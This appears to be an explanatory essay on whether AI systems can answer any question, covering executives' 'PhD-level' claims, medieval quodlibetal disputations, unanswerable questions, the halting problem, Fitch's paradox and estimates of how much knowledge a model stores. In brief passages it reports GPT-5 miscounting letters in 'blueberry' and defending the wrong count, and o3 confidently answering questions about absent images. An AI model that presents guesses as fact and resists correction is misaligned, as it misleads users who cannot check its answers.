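# Could an AI system answer any question? What the claim means and how to test broad expert-level knowledge

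## What the claim says and who has made it

The claim that an AI system can answer any question, or can answer it as well as a specialist would, is about language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Grok. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and to reason. Users can then ask the same model about tax law, Greek grammar and virology, and it almost always produces a reply. Company executives have compared this range to human qualifications, especially the doctorate. Few have said outright that a system can answer everything, but several have come close, and they have promised different things.

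### The claims of 2025 and 2026

The comparison with the doctorate goes back at least to June 2024, when Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of the AI company OpenAI, predicted that its models would reach "PhD-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk made a stronger claim on 9 July 2025, at the launch of Grok 4, a model from his company xAI. According to Axios (2025), in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, he first called the model "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", a few minutes later put it at doctoral level "in everything", and a minute after that said it was better than doctoral level. Musk limited one version of the claim to "academic questions", on which he said Grok 4 was "better than Ph.D. level in every subject, no exceptions", as Buntz (2025) reported in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across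 all fields*. He also conceded that the model "may lack common sense", according to The Star in *Elon Musk says his new AI model 'better than PhD level'*.

The main evidence at the launch was a score on a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, which span more than 100 disciplines. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% working alone and closed-book, meaning it answered from what it had stored. It scored 38.6% with tools such as web search and running code, and a version in which several AI agents work on a problem together scored 44.4%. Buntz replied that xAI had released no data on the model's accuracy or on how often it hallucinates, or presents false statements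 as fact.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, was the first model that "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", he said, as the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch, GPT-5 was described as "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to Gulf News in *OpenAI's GPT-5 is here*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) supported the claim with test results, including a score of 88.4% without tools for the most powerful version of the model on GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing". In *Blueberry Hill*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025)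 describes a conversation in which GPT-5 gave a wrong count of the letter b in "blueberry" and defended it against objections.

By September 2026 the claim was being phrased in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system with human-level intelligence in all areas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman offered this as a personal belief, and Android Authority noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. He pointed to Astra's skill at operating a computer and to its result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that score as 99.9%. The foundation that runs the benchmark saw meaningful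 progress in the result but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as reported by Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Altman had recently described AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

More recently, on 2 November 2026, The Express Tribune ran the headline *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), which compares AI with top scientists rather than ordinary PhD holders but qualifies the claim with "mostly". Musk, by contrast, had put Grok 4 above doctoral level in everything in 2025. By September 2026 he was predicting that AI would outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, as Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Musk's two statements are consistent only if answering academic questions above doctoral level falls well short of outperforming people in a field. That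 distinction is reasonable, but the phrase "better than PhD level in everything" doesn't convey it.

### The same offer in Athens and Paris

People offered to answer any question long before AI systems existed. In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), Callicles tells Socrates that his guest Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric visiting Athens, has just been urging everyone in the house to ask whatever they like and promising to answer it all. Gorgias confirms the offer and explains that "nobody has asked me anything new for many years now". He infers from the questions people have asked him that he can answer any question they could ask. A benchmark score can tempt people to make the same inference, though benchmark designers at least choose their questions with some care.

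Socrates' friend Chaerephon takes up the offer by asking what Gorgias' art is. If Gorgias had his brother's skill, Chaerephon explains, one would call him a doctor, and if he had Aristophon's, a painter. Gorgias' follower Polus answers in his place, saying that the arts come from experience, that the best men take part in the best of them, and that Gorgias practises the finest. The reply is fluent and on the subject but does not name the art, and Socrates observes that Polus is not quite answering the question. In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Meno*, Socrates says that Gorgias trained people to give "a bold and grand answer to any question", as experts would (quoted in the LitCharts guide to the work).

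Medieval universities held formal events, called quodlibetal disputations (from *de quolibet*, "about anything"), at which a master of theology took questions on any subject from the audience. *Theological Quodlibeta in the Middle Ages* (2007) dates the surviving records to between about 1230 and 1330, most of them from Paris, and says the disputations took place shortly before Christmas and Easter. Corran writes in *'Better to let scandal arise than to relinquish the truth'* that participants put arguments for and against in a first session, and the master gave a resolution in a second session on a later day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Literary Forms of Medieval Philosophy* describes the procedure for disputations in general. A student, the *respondens*, first sorted the arguments and gave a provisional answer under the master's supervision. The master later "determined"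 the question by giving his own answer and replying to every argument against it. In quodlibetal disputations the master had no notice of the questions, so the interval between the sessions was useful to him. Some members of the audience chose questions to embarrass a particular master over views he had already stated.

One list of questions put to Thomas Aquinas, *Quaestiones Quodlibetales*, includes whether a monk sins mortally by eating meat and whether a glorified body can occupy the same place as another body. Other masters dealt with tithes, commercial profit, royal taxation and the right of condemned prisoners to escape. Marmursztejn (2006), in *A Normative Power in the Making*, argues that by taking on such varied questions, the theologians claimed a "universal competence" to judge all things. But Corran found that on moral questions the masters often restated what was already in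 the manuals for confessors, and points out that nobody could have had a new answer ready on every possible topic.

Even so, "anything" had limits. Moonan, in *Aquinas's Quodlibet XII, qu. 14*, sums up the rule as questions "from anyone in the appropriate group, and about anything arguably not inappropriate". Faculties of Arts, for example, did not allow strictly theological topics. Moonan says the questions came from masters of the faculty or some other suitable body, whereas Corran and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say anyone in the audience could ask, including many people from outside the faculty. This may be because Moonan is writing about medieval universities in general and Corran about theology at Paris. Rules also limited who could answer. According to Piron (2006), in *Franciscan Quodlibeta in Southern Studia and at Paris*, the Dominicans, a religious order with its own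 schools, decided in 1280 to reserve these disputations for lecturers who held the degree of master of theology and, with some exceptions, for the order's leading schools. Piron also shows that three Franciscans held such disputations without any university degree.

Moonan discusses a half-serious question that Aquinas answered, whether truth is stronger than wine, the king and woman. Aquinas first objected that the four are not things of one kind and so cannot be compared as they stand. He then compared them by their power to change a human heart and concluded that truth is the strongest. A master could thus correct a question before answering it.

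### Three readings of the claim

Polus, Aquinas and Musk promised different things, and one example shows the differences. How many people were in the hall when Aquinas answered the question about truth and wine? The question has a correct answer, but suppose that no surviving document records it.

On the weakest reading, the claim is that a system gives some relevant reply to any question. A paragraph on the public character of quodlibetal disputations would meet this standard, and so would an unsupported answer of "about two hundred". Polus also met it when he answered questions in Athens.

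The expert claim is that the system correctly answers any question that a specialist in the relevant field could answer, and says so when nobody knows the answer. Defining and measuring expert level is a separate difficulty. A historian of medieval universities could describe who came to these occasions and would add that no head count survives. A system that did the same would meet the expert claim. A system that put attendance at "about two hundred" would fail it, even if the number happened to be right, because it would have presented a guess as knowledge.

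Under the literal claim, the system answers every question correctly, so it must give the actual number. The historian's honest reply fails this test and a lucky guess passes, although nobody could tell that the guess was right. Plato raised this problem of judging in the *Charmides*. The three readings are therefore not points on one scale that a system passes in order as it improves. Training a model to guess less can bring it closer to meeting the expert claim while making it reply to fewer questions.

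The expert claim therefore depends on abstention and calibration as well as correct answers. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying that one does not know. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and the rate at which it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence in each, about ninety are correct. Readers who cannot check an answer have to rely on calibration, which an accuracy score does not measure.

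Most of the modern statements are best read as versions of the expert claim. The comparison with a doctorate ties "every subject, no exceptions" to what people with doctorates can do, although the phrase sounds literal. Altman's sentence about GPT-5 is harder to classify because, read strictly, it describes how a conversation feels, and Gorgias' audiences could have described talking to him in the same way.

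### Evidence for one reading, offered for another

A test in OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement shows how much the weak claim and the expert claim differ. OpenAI removed the images from a benchmark of questions about images. An older model, o3, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. By the weak claim, o3 was the better system because it had a reply for nearly everything, but it did very badly by the expert claim. A comment from the University of Edinburgh objected that GPT-5 has no idea whether anything it says is accurate. The drop to 9% is evidence against such a sweeping objection, but the worry remains because a missing image is easier to notice than most gaps in knowledge.

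OpenAI's announcement reports that, with web search on and the model reasoning before it replied, GPT-5's answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. This is a large improvement, but the expert claim concerns how often the system is wrong, which readers can't work out from this figure without knowing o3's error rate. The figure is also weak evidence about what GPT-5 can answer without web search.

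Musk moves between two claims of different strength. The weaker is that a system is smarter than graduate students "in all disciplines simultaneously". This requires only a higher total across all fields than any one student has, and a system could reach that by being middling in every field, since a chemist knows little Sanskrit. The stronger claim is that it is better than doctoral level in every subject, which requires beating chemists at chemistry and Sanskritists at Sanskrit. Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam fits the weaker claim much better. Specialists wrote the questions and supplied the answers, and Grok 4 on its own missed about three quarters of them, though it may well have outscored any one of those specialists over the whole set.

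On the day Altman spoke of an expert in anything, OpenAI's announcement also reported results on work tasks. On an internal benchmark covering more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases. That was a striking result in August 2025, but the experts did better in the other half, on tasks that OpenAI had picked.

Astra's results a year later were far stronger, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. These results are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that the model can answer questions in law or medieval history. ARC-AGI-3 is even less relevant to whether it can, because it measures what Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales described to Information Age as "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", roughly the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems.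 A system could do well on it while knowing few facts. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made the general point in Information Age that a high score establishes strong performance on that benchmark, and that claiming a different category of intelligence requires a separate argument.

Critics also mix the readings. Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such a finding would count against Brockman's claim about general intelligence, but it would not refute the expert claim if the trivial thing were, say, tying a shoelace. Healy's blueberry example is more relevant because counting letters is a matter of answering a question, and one wrong count refutes the literal claim. It is weaker evidence against the expert claim, since one of Healy's students asked GPT-5 the same question and got the right number, and two conversations are too few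 to show which result was the exception. Healy also thought it unfair for a company to "borrow charisma from all the hype" and then blame users for believing it.

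## Questions that no system can answer correctly

One question that no system can answer correctly is enough to refute the literal claim, and such questions are easy to find. Many of them still have a good reply, so this section first distinguishes a reply from an answer.

### What counts as an answer

Many theories of questions start from C. L. Hamblin's 1973 idea that a question offers a choice between propositions, which are its possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Its possible answers include "Jimmy Carter was", which is correct, and "Gerald Ford was", which is incorrect. "I don't know" is a sensible reply, but Hamblin would not count it as an answer.

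A question can also take something for granted. By Belnap and Steel's definition, which the encyclopedia uses, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. The example presupposes that the USA had exactly one president in 1978. Theorists call a reply that denies a presupposition a corrective answer, and most of them do not count it as a direct answer.

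Semantic theories of questions disagree about what counts as an answer. If Paul and Nina are the only people coming to dinner, Hamblin accepts "Paul is coming" as an answer to "Who is coming?", while Groenendijk and Stokhof require the complete list. In inquisitive semantics, a more recent school, any reply that resolves the issue counts. Conditional questions are awkward for some of these theories. If someone asks whether Bill will come if Ann does, and Ann is staying at home, "Ann isn't coming" makes the question moot without resolving it in the way the asker intended. An examiner who accepts only direct answers would mark that reply wrong, although it is probably the most useful reply available.

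The literal claim can therefore fail because a question has no true answer, or because it has one that the system cannot find or give.

### Ordinary questions without an answer

The best count of such questions comes from VizWiz, an app that lets blind and visually impaired users take a picture and ask a question about it aloud. Employees or volunteers then answer. Gurari and colleagues collected 31,173 pairs of pictures and questions with the users' permission and had online workers write new answers or mark the questions as unanswerable. *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* (Davis, 2020) reports that 28% were unanswerable. Users could not see that a picture was blurred, recordings often started a word or two late, and some contained no question.

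The figure describes what a photograph shows, so it is weak evidence about what is unknowable. Someone standing in the user's kitchen could probably have answered many of the questions. But the questions came from people who needed to know something, whereas most collections of this type pair good photographs with questions written to be answerable. Davis found no comparable collection of questions from sighted people.

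Davis sorts unanswerable questions about pictures into thirteen kinds and illustrates most of them with a photograph of a picnic. They range from questions about hidden details (is the woman in the brown shirt barefoot?) to nonsense questions (what did the rug eat for lunch?). Fewer categories are enough for questions in general.

Some questions have a false presupposition. "What color is the horse?" has no answer if the picture contains no horse. The philosopher Peter Lipton gives the traditional example on the page *Can a question be a question without an answer?* (2005), which is asking someone who never beat their dog whether they have stopped. Lipton says this is still a question, with a good reply but no answer. Davis recommends denying the premise and, where possible, clearing up the confusion behind it, as in "Those aren't boots, they're black sandals." OpenAI used questions of this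 kind in its test with the missing images, and o3 gave confident answers most of the time.

False premises can be hard to spot. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had online workers write 53,775 questions that seemed relevant to a paragraph but that it didn't answer. In a small sample that Davis (2021) tabulates, 21% swapped a name, number or date for another, 20% used an antonym, and 7% turned out to be answerable. Davis classes all the rest as questions with an invalid premise, which seems too broad. For example, "Who discovered Y. pestis?" was asked about a paragraph that mentions the bacterium only as the cause of the Black Death. Alexandre Yersin discovered it in 1894, but the paragraph leaves this out. Such questions, where the paragraph implies no answer, made up 24% of the sample.

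Other questions are ambiguous or leave out a necessary detail. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can mean "Which of these countries does Jones live in?" or "Does Jones live in any of them?" A question about the maximum dose of a drug has no definite answer until the person names the drug. The right response is usually to ask what the person means, or to answer each reading separately.

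Some questions may have no right answer, and chess offers an uncontroversial example. A program such as AlphaZero outputs a move for any arrangement of pieces, even one in which White has two kings. But chess has no rule for whether an opponent must checkmate both kings or only one, because the situation cannot arise in a game, so there is no best move. Only a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements have one king on each side. Davis points out that a human therefore gives a better answer than the best chess program on the vast majority of boards, by saying that the problem is meaningless.

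More serious examples are disputed. George, who answers the same query as Lipton, cites the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Some mathematicians believe there is no correct answer to whether it is true. Some physicists believe the same about a particle's exact position and velocity at a given moment. A system that replied "yes" or "no" to either question would take a side in the dispute without saying so.

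In the largest group, a fact exists but the answerer lacks the information. Davis repeats a story attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, in which one person asks whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment. Another says they have no idea, and the first replies, "Think harder." Everyone can see that thinking won't help, though it is hard to explain how they know. Thinking also can't reveal how many people were in Aquinas's hall, because that information is lost, or what a stranger is thinking, because it is private. Letting a model reason for an hour before it replies doesn't help it answer such questions.

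Whether a question can be answered sometimes depends on what information the answerer can get. A photograph of a picnic can't show whether a woman there has perfect pitch, but a friend of hers may know. A robot at the picnic could learn more than the photograph shows by moving its camera, waiting for people to stand up, or asking. Some future events may be impossible for anyone to predict. Svozil (2007) counts the random occurrence of single quantum events among the things that physics makes unknowable. If nothing in the present determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, better instruments won't reveal the time in advance.

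A question can also have an answer that a system cannot express. In 2019, Lample and Charton built a program that took a formula and returned a formula for its integral. The integral of sin(sin(*x*)) exists, but it cannot be written using the standard functions (powers, sines, logarithms and so on), and Davis notes that the same is true of the vast majority of formulas of any complexity. The program could not reply that an integral has no such formula, so it returned one anyway, which was bound to be wrong. It scored almost perfectly in testing because its developers tested it only on formulas whose integrals can be written with the standard functions.

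### A question about one's own reply

Even a system with perfect records of the past and sensors everywhere, which would remove many of these obstacles, could not answer some questions correctly. The simplest is "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?"

Suppose a system must reply "yes" or "no" to the question "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" Replying "yes" would be wrong because its answer is not "no", and replying "no" would be wrong because its answer is "no". Daryl McCullough posted a version about someone called Jack in 2004, which olcott (2023) quotes in *The Psychology of Self-Reference*.

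In *Objective and Subjective Specifications*, Hehner (2018) uses a variant: "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?" Carol is wrong whether she answers "yes" or "no", for the same reasons as before. The correct answer is "no", and everyone except Carol can give it. If the word in the question is "yes" instead, everyone, including Carol, can correctly answer "yes". Hehner also constructs a version that no respondent can answer correctly: "Can anyone correctly answer 'no' to this question?" The correct answer is "no", but Hehner has to exclude himself from the set of respondents to say so.

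The trap depends on allowing Carol only two words. Given more, she could truthfully say that neither word would be correct coming from her. A questioner might insist that this remark amounts to "no" and therefore counts as her answer, which would bring the contradiction back. Carol would then need to distinguish answering a question from commenting on it, the same distinction that separates direct answers from corrective ones. Either way, she can explain the problem in a full sentence, but the literal claim still fails because it covers every question, including those that allow only "yes" or "no".

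### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing used the same kind of twist as the one in Carol's question to prove a limit on a practical question for programmers, whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Hehner's version of the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a program called *halts* can read the text of any program and always reports correctly whether that program "stops" or "loops".
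2. Write a second program, *twist*, which begins by running *halts* on the text of *twist* itself.
3. If *halts* reports "stops", *twist* goes into an endless loop. If *halts* reports "loops", *twist* stops.
4. Whatever *halts* reports about *twist* is therefore wrong, so no program can do what step 1 describes.

The recursion theorem, given in the EECS 70 course notes *Self-Reference and Uncomputability*, shows that *twist* can refer to its own text. It guarantees that, for any program P with two inputs, one can construct a program Q that behaves as P would if P's second input were a description of Q. The proof also assumes that *twist* can call *halts*, that *halts* always returns an answer, and that memory is unlimited.

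An AI system that runs on a computer is a program, so it too must sometimes give a wrong answer, or none, about whether a program halts. It can still be possible to find out whether a particular program halts, because Turing ruled out only a general method that works every time. For example, once we know what *halts* reports about *twist*, we can work out what *twist* will do. A program that may also reply "can't tell" need never be wrong, and software engineers use such tools.

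Hehner disputes the usual conclusion. Suppose *twist* is written in one programming language and *halts* in another, and programs in the first language cannot call programs in the second. Then *twist* cannot call *halts*, and step 2 fails. Computer scientists reply that one could translate *halts* into the first language and apply the proof to the translation. Hehner answers that a translation may not preserve correctness when the task depends on who performs it, as Carol's question does, and that nobody has shown that the halting question is different.

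Hehner reports that computer scientists almost unanimously reject this position, and they seem to be right. Whether *twist* stops depends on *twist* and the programs it calls, and the correct answer is the same whoever gives it. A faithful translation also gives the same output for the same text. Hehner calls his own reason "weak" and says writing the program would settle the matter.

The assumption of unlimited memory is easier to challenge, because real computers have finite memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory must either stop or repeat an earlier state, so in principle an observer can wait to see which happens. But *n* bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states, so for an ordinary laptop the wait could exceed the age of the universe many times over. The objection is therefore correct in principle but gives little practical support to the literal claim that an AI system could answer any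 question.

### Predictions from inside the world

A chatbot cannot correctly tell you whether you will type 0 or 1 next if you read its prediction and then type the other digit. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that no amount of computing power would help, even in a universe where the present completely determines the future. If P is the prediction and A is the later action, a correct prediction requires P = A. But if the predictor reveals P to someone who always does the opposite, then A = not-P. A correct prediction would then require P = not-P, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on free will, because a simple program that reads the prediction and outputs the other digit would have the same effect.

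Earlier philosophers objected that the predictor might win by calculating faster than its opponent. Rummens and Cuypers reply by fixing a time for the prediction that leaves the opponent a chance to react. They also show that the predictor can fail even when it knows what the opponent will do. Suppose it always writes 0 when it can find no solution. Then everybody, including the predictor, knows that the action will be 1, but if the predictor wrote 1, the action would change to 0. The argument does require that the opponent learn the prediction, as users do when a system tells them what they will do. An observer outside the universe could predict everything, and somebody who put the prediction in a sealed envelope could predict this one choice.

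*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) turns this into a theorem about anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics permit, and let *u* be one of those histories. An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the device's configuration in that history, including the question put to it. The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its final output, +1 for yes or −1 for no, and each output occurs in at least one history. A fact about the world is also a function of the history, Γ(*u*). The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ of Γ, there is some setup *x* such that in every history where *X*(*u*) = *x*, the output is the correct answer to "Is Γ(*u*) = γ?"

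Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no function that it cannot infer. One such function is the opposite of the device's output, Γ(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*). To indicate correctly whether Γ is +1, the device would have to output +1 exactly when it outputs −1.

Wolpert gives a physical example. A computer in a deterministic universe displays its answer at time *t*. *H* is the set of states that the universe could be in at a later time if the display reads "yes" at *t*. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside *H* at that later time. If it displays "yes", the universe will be in *H*, so the correct answer is "no". If it displays "no", and the laws of physics never merge two different states into one, the universe will be outside *H*, so the correct answer is "yes". Giving the computer more time, or a program that already contains the correct answer, does not help.

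The argument requires only that the device belong to the universe it describes. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later paper on the same devices, adds that the limits would hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for agents that could compute more than any ordinary computer or send signals faster than light.

The theorem rules out a single device that answers every question correctly, which is what the literal claim describes. It does not produce a question that defeats every device, because Wolpert also proves that for any given function, some device infers it. The examples above concern the device's own output, which few people ask about, and Wolpert concedes that the limits are "often" irrelevant for that reason. The definition also restricts the device to yes-or-no answers, as Carol's questioner did.

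### Truths that nobody could know

In the cases of Carol and Wolpert's devices, somebody or something else can give the answer. In 1963, Frederic Fitch published an argument about truths that nobody could know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the argument to an anonymous referee's report from 1945. Sixty years after the report, scholars identified the referee as the logician Alonzo Church. In the argument, K*p* means "somebody at some time knows that *p*".

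1. Suppose that for every truth it is possible that somebody knows it.
2. Suppose also that there is a truth *p* that nobody ever knows. Then "*p*, and not K*p*" is true.
3. By step 1, it is possible that somebody knows "*p*, and not K*p*".
4. Anyone who knew this would know both parts. They would know *p*, so K*p* would be true.
5. They would also know that not K*p*. Since people can only know what is true, K*p* would be false.
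6. That is a contradiction, so nobody could know "*p*, and not K*p*", and step 3 is false.

Anyone who keeps step 1 must therefore give up step 2 and accept that every truth is known by somebody at some time. Besides the two suppositions, the proof needs the principles that anyone who knows a conjunction knows its parts and that whatever is known is true. It also needs two principles about possibility, which let us conclude that something is impossible once we have proved it false.

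Aquinas's audience again provides an example. Suppose it is true that "the number of people in the hall was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was." Anyone who learned that the number was odd would make the second half of that statement false.

Philosophers disagree about whether the proof fails, and where. Timothy Williamson pointed out that someone who adopts intuitionistic logic, in which "not not *p*" does not imply *p*, can avoid the conclusion that every truth is known by somebody. But they must still accept that if nobody ever knows that the number was odd, it was not odd, which is hard to believe about a head count. Dorothy Edgington proposed that someone in a different possible situation could know what is true in ours. Williamson replied that it is unclear how a thinker with no causal connection to our world could have thoughts about it in particular. Neil Tennant keeps the principle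 in step 1 but restricts it to truths that somebody could know without contradiction. Critics call this restriction ad hoc, but even if it is justified, adopting it means accepting that some truths are unknowable.

Fitch's argument is about knowledge, but the literal claim requires only correct answers. A system could say "the number was odd, and nobody will ever know it" and be right by luck. The proof rules out a system that knows every truth, unless somebody already knows every truth without the system.

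### Quine and Hilbert

Some philosophers would object that a question nobody could ever answer is not a real question. W. V. Quine described this position in "The Limits of Knowledge", in a passage that George quotes. On this view, people learn language from one another in observable circumstances, and only observation ultimately ties words to the world. If a question could never be answered even in principle, Quine writes, "language has parted its moorings, and the question has no meaning".

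This would remove some of the counterexamples, but not all of them. Quine's standard excludes only questions that are unanswerable *in principle*, and somebody could have counted the heads in Aquinas's hall. Dave can answer the question about Carol, and any function that one of Wolpert's devices cannot infer can be inferred by another device. All of these questions are meaningful by Quine's standard, yet for each one there is a system that cannot answer it.

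The standard is open to doubt. Philosophers began using Fitch's proof in the 1970s against the related view that every meaningful statement is verifiable. A defender of Quine could reply that the question about the odd number passes the test, because somebody might have counted the audience, and the answer would then have been different. *The Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1967) discusses a stricter requirement, that a questioner must know what kind of answer they are looking for. It describes someone who asks about the meaning of life without knowing what would count as an answer, and later falls in love and feels they have found it.

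David Hilbert was similarly confident about mathematics. In a lecture in Paris in 1900, he said that it must be possible to settle every definite mathematical problem exactly, either by answering it or by proving that no solution is possible. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms includes basic arithmetic, and a program could list its axioms, then there are arithmetical statements the system can neither prove nor refute. People often say that this result and Turing's ended Hilbert's hopes.

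Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. That settles the problem by Hilbert's own standard, which accepted a proof of impossibility as a solution. The first problem on his list, the continuum hypothesis, is less clearly settled. Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it, but mathematicians who think it is nevertheless true or false still want to know which.

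### What survives

The claim that an AI system could answer any question is false if taken literally. A yes-or-no question about the system's own reply, such as "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", refutes it without any assumption about physics or computing, because either answer would be wrong. For readers who consider that a trick, the halting problem also refutes the claim for every system that is a program. In practice, lost records and private thoughts are the more common obstacles.

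The expert claim requires only a reply as good as a specialist could give, and most of the questions above have one. For example, a system could reply that the picture contains no horse, that the rules of chess don't cover two white kings, or that no procedure solves every equation of the kind Hilbert asked about. Questions about the system's own reply are a small exception. Dave can answer the question about Carol, so a specialist could answer the same question about an AI system, even though the system itself could not answer it directly. Anyone who makes the expert claim should either leave out these questions or accept an explanation in place of a yes or no.

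Saying that a question can't be answered takes knowledge of its own. Davis distinguishes "I don't think it's possible to tell" from "I can't judge", which leaves open that somebody else could. A historian has to know what the archives contain to say that no head count survives from a medieval disputation, and a mathematician needs a proof to say that an integral has no formula in the standard functions. "Nobody knows" can also be false, and for an open problem it becomes false once somebody solves it.

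## How a system could come to have an answer

Until 20 November 2026, the right answer to "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" was that nobody knew. On that day a mathematician announced a proof. A language model could now have the answer because it was trained on text about the proof or found the announcement on the web. A system with enough mathematical ability could also have worked out a proof itself. Doctors in 1987 could not have learned in any of these ways whether certain heart drugs saved lives, because nobody had yet made the measurements that the answer depended on.

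### What a model can store

A language model's knowledge is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and nobody can simply read off the facts they contain. To estimate how much knowledge a model can hold, researchers train models on invented data whose information content they can calculate in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

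Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people and trained models on them from scratch. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work, in varied wording. Sixteen yes-or-no choices distinguish 65,536 possibilities, so a birth date, one of 67,200, carries about 16 bits. A university, one of 300, carries about 8 bits. The city of work adds no further information, because it follows from the employer. A whole biography carries about 48 bits, not counting the name.

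Allen-Zhu and Li measured how accurately a trained model reproduced the facts, used that to calculate the minimum information it must contain, and divided the result by the number of parameters. They found about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and several designs, provided each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training. The figure is for facts that a user can get by asking a question, such as when somebody was born, and not only by quoting the start of the original sentence.

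On this estimate, a model with a trillion parameters holds two trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is enough for about 40 billion of the invented biographies, roughly five for every person alive. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated that a model with only 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But the training text for one leading model of 2024 took up about 7 terabytes, 28 times the capacity of a trillion-parameter model, so even a model that large could not keep it word for word. Its parameters also have to provide grammar and reasoning.

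The figure of 7 terabytes comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *How much do language models memorize?*, estimates a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of 64 symbols, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Such a string carries 704 bits, and because it has no pattern, a model can predict it only by having memorised it. The researchers calculated how many bits were still needed to write down a string using the model's predictions, and counted the bits saved as memorised information. As they added strings, the total rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

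Morris and colleagues noted the gap between 3.6 and 2 but did not fully explain it. Part of it probably comes from the task. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to learn English sentences and attach each fact to a name, while Morris and colleagues' models only had to continue strings exactly as they had appeared. The amount of repetition also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings each, which makes about two billion presentations. That is some 20,000 for each string in a dataset just large enough to fill their largest model. The lower figure is more relevant to how many questions a model can answer.

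Estimates from 2026 have not settled the matter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random sequences of zeros and ones. They repeated some sequences far more often than others, much as real text repeats some facts more than others. Their models were still improving slowly when training ended.

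Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that such figures are too low because researchers train for too short a time and don't tune the training enough. They presented each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the narrowest model that could memorise all of them. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each word. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each small increase in width multiplied the number of facts that fit. This doesn't necessarily mean that capacity is far greater than 2 bits per parameter, because the models also contain a table with a row of numbers for every name and object, and the table grew along with the facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so as the number of facts grows, that table must hold more and more of the information. The largest dataset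 had only 49,920 facts.

Excluding that result, the range of 0.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter would give a trillion-parameter model roughly 60 to 450 gigabytes. All the estimates come from much smaller models and artificial data, so the 250-gigabyte figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

### Facts that text seldom repeats

A model with ample capacity can still lack a fact because it saw that fact too rarely in training. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by searching the training text of several models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents,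 and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

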